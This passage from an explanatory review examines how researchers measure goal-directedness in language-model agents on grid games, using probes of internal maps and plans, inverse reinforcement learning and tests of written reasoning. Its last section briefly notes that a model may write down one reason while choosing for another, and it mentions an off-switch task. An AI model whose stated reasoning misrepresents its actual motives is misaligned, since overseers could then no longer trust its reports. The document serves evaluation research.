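The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. The agent's performance did not change significantly, and they conclude that incidental features of the layout did not drive its behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent's average can hide such effects. If the original grids were random, mirroring them would help an agent that tends to turn right on some grids and hurt it on about as many others, so its average would stay the same. A stronger test would check whether results differ more between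 a grid and its mirror image than between repeated attempts at the same grid.

Layouts with several possible goals were more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and got through in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. In another layout, two routes were equally short, so step counts could not have revealed a preference between them. One route contained a useless key, which the agent picked up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues also ran the grid without the key, but they don't report how often the agent took the same route, so some of the preference may have been for that side of the grid. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance with about 100 runs each.

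### Reading a map and a plan from the model

To find out why the agent made wrong moves, Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A small neural network probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe on 11-by-11 grids. The neural network probe recognised most goal squares, but it also labelled several of their neighbours as the goal and often missed walls.

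The researchers then asked whether the agent's moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. The last column of this table covers only moves that were wrong on the real grid.

| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
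| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That explanation fits the sparser grids well, but it fits the mazes, where the agent made most of its mistakes, much less well. In a grid with few walls, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of looking right on any map. A probe that misses walls will also produce maps on which heading straight for the goal looks right, whether or not the model missed those walls too.

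Overall, the real grid accounted for 86.9% of the agent's moves, and the decoded map accounted for 82.5%. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes any move more likely to count as right. An evaluator could estimate how much of the agreement is due to chance by comparing the agent's wrong moves with maps decoded from other grids of the same size.

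Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. With the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because an agent in a corridor often repeats its last move. The share of map squares decoded correctly fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Once the model had reasoned, its activity apparently contained less about the surroundings and more about the next move.

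### Looking for an internal estimate of cost

The researchers also trained probes to read the distance to the goal, which is the closest thing in their experiments to an estimate of how many more steps will count against the agent. The best probe was off by 2.7 steps on average. But an agent needs some idea of distance to find its way at all, so this result isn't evidence that it tries to keep the number of steps low.

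To find an agent's estimate of the step penalty, an evaluator would have to vary the penalty independently of the distance, on maps where the agent learns the penalty by watching its score. If the prompt stated the penalty, a probe might only be detecting that number. The evaluator would train the probe on some penalties and layouts and test it on others. The probe should fail in episodes where the score is hidden, because the agent has no way to learn the penalty.

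The most informative episodes would be those in which the agent misestimates the penalty. If the probe decodes a penalty of 5 when the true penalty is 1, and the agent takes the route that suits a penalty of 5, then the agent's estimate explains its choice better than the true penalty does. The evaluator would also have to change the estimate inside the model and check whether the agent switches routes only where the penalty should affect the choice.

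That last step has proved difficult even for the positions of the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues could change the agent's move only by altering every layer at once. This replaces almost everything the model has computed at the affected points in the text, so it shows little about where the information is or how the model uses it. Outside researchers could not run such a test on GPT-5 mini because OpenAI has not published its weights. Of the five models in the grid game, only Qwen3 has published weights, and it won only one episode.

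### Many objectives behind one choice

Even a perfectly skilled agent can leave its objective unclear. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what an agent is rewarded for or what it values from its behaviour. The basic difficulty, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states, is that infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour observed in any single task.

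*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why an agent's behaviour may not reveal its values. An agent that values every outcome equally may do anything, so no behaviour can rule out this indifference. Multiplying all rewards by 10, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Finally, two genuinely different sets of values may lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the agent is observed. Observing the agent in a new environment can fix this last problem, but observing it for longer in the same environment can't.

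The second reason needs care in grid games. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference if the agent goes on collecting rewards forever, as Amin and Singh assume. But when an episode ends at the exit, a step penalty, which subtracts a point at every step, gives the agent a reason to leave sooner.

These two maps differ only in the position of the hazard (H). A is the agent, E the exit and # a wall.

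```
   Map 1          Map 2

  #######        #######
  #..H..#        #.....#
  #.###.#        #.###.#
  #A...E#        #A.H.E#
  #######        #######
```

On both maps, the straight route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 8. On Map 1, the hazard is on the detour, so an agent that minimizes steps and an agent that avoids hazards will both go straight. On Map 2, the hazard is on the straight route, so only the agent that avoids hazards will take the detour.

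Repeating Map 1 doesn't help, even if the agent is sometimes inconsistent. Let $w_s$ be the weight it gives to a step and $w_h$ the weight it gives to a hazard. If it chooses in the same way as the agents in the earlier model of scanning, the probabilities of going straight are

$$P_1 = \sigma(4w_s + w_h), \qquad P_2 = \sigma(4w_s - w_h)$$

where the weights now include how consistently the agent chooses. If it goes straight 90% of the time on Map 1, the evaluator learns only that $4w_s + w_h \approx 2.2$. All three agents in this table fit.

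| Agent | Weight on a step | Weight on a hazard | Goes straight on Map 1 | Goes straight on Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves steps | 0.55 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Avoids hazards | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Does both | 0.275 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this problem in general. If two reward functions lead to the same pattern of noisy choices, no amount of that data can tell them apart. The paper adds that an evaluator often doesn't need to. For example, someone who will only use the agent on maps like Map 1 can predict its route without knowing which objective it has.

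With both maps, an evaluator can solve for the two weights. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few environments, and that this number grows with the logarithm of the number of states. They also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With any single maze, the best method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5 points. Choosing further mazes to distinguish between the remaining explanations reduced the error.

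However, their method assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which brings back the original confound. An agent that wants to avoid hazards but overlooks the way round will go straight on both maps and appear to prefer saving steps. Before interpreting the agent's choice on Map 2, an evaluator should therefore run separate episodes, telling it to avoid the hazard in some and to take the shortest route in others. If it can follow both instructions, its choice without them is much better evidence of what it prefers.

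### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system but doesn't reveal a goal inside it. One of their reasons is that a goal can always be described more specifically. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win, or to win in under an hour. Similarly, an agent that leaves the grid in 23 steps may have the goal of leaving, of leaving in few steps, or of leaving within 50 steps.

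They also doubt that looking inside a model will settle the matter, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a harder problem than the one Arghal and colleagues faced, since their probes used the activity of a single model as it processed a grid. But the result suggests that a probe for step cost in one model might not work in another.

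The objection is a good reason not to treat a high value of GD as the discovery of a goal. Some descriptions are still better than others, because descriptions that fit the same past behaviour can make different predictions. "Saves steps" and "avoids hazards" fit an agent's behaviour on Map 1 equally well, but at most one will predict its route on Map 2. Finer descriptions can be tested too. An agent that only wants to leave within 50 steps has no reason to hurry when the exit is 10 steps away, while an agent that wants to take as few steps as possible does.

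An evaluator can make the test fair by writing down what each description predicts for, say, 40 new maps before running the agent. The comparison should include a simple rule such as "always goes straight", because a claim about objectives adds little if that rule predicts the routes equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers are open about their assumptions, and they recommend studying agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints. Their argument is strongest when two descriptions make the same predictions in every testable condition, because the choice between them is then up to the observer.

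### What written reasoning can add

Text that a model writes before it acts can reveal beliefs that its moves don't. In the off-switch task, the written reasoning showed that the model had misread the interruption tile. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again and then didn't, which shows that it had thought of doing so.

A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of its motive. The model may choose the short route for one reason and write down another, or write nothing about steps although they affected its choice. Rajcic and Søgaard add that people who interpret such logs by hand bring in their own judgement. An evaluator can reduce this problem by having readers label the reasoning without seeing which route the agent took, then checking whether mentions of steps predict the route on maps like Map 2. A more direct test is to edit the reasoning, for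 example by changing "each step costs a point" to "steps are free", and let the model continue. If the route changes, the sentence probably affected the choice. Otherwise, the model may have relied on the displayed score or on something it never wrote down.

None of this evidence is available for the grid game. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka prompted agents to output exactly one action and no explanation. The GPT and Gemini models could still reason privately at their default settings, but the researchers analysed only the actions. They could rerun the game and ask for a sentence of explanation before each move, although this might change the behaviour they want to explain. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, reasoning greatly affected how well Qwen3-8B weighed costs. Half of the episodes should therefore keep the original prompt, to show whether asking for explanations changes the success rate,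 the number of steps or the amount of scanning.
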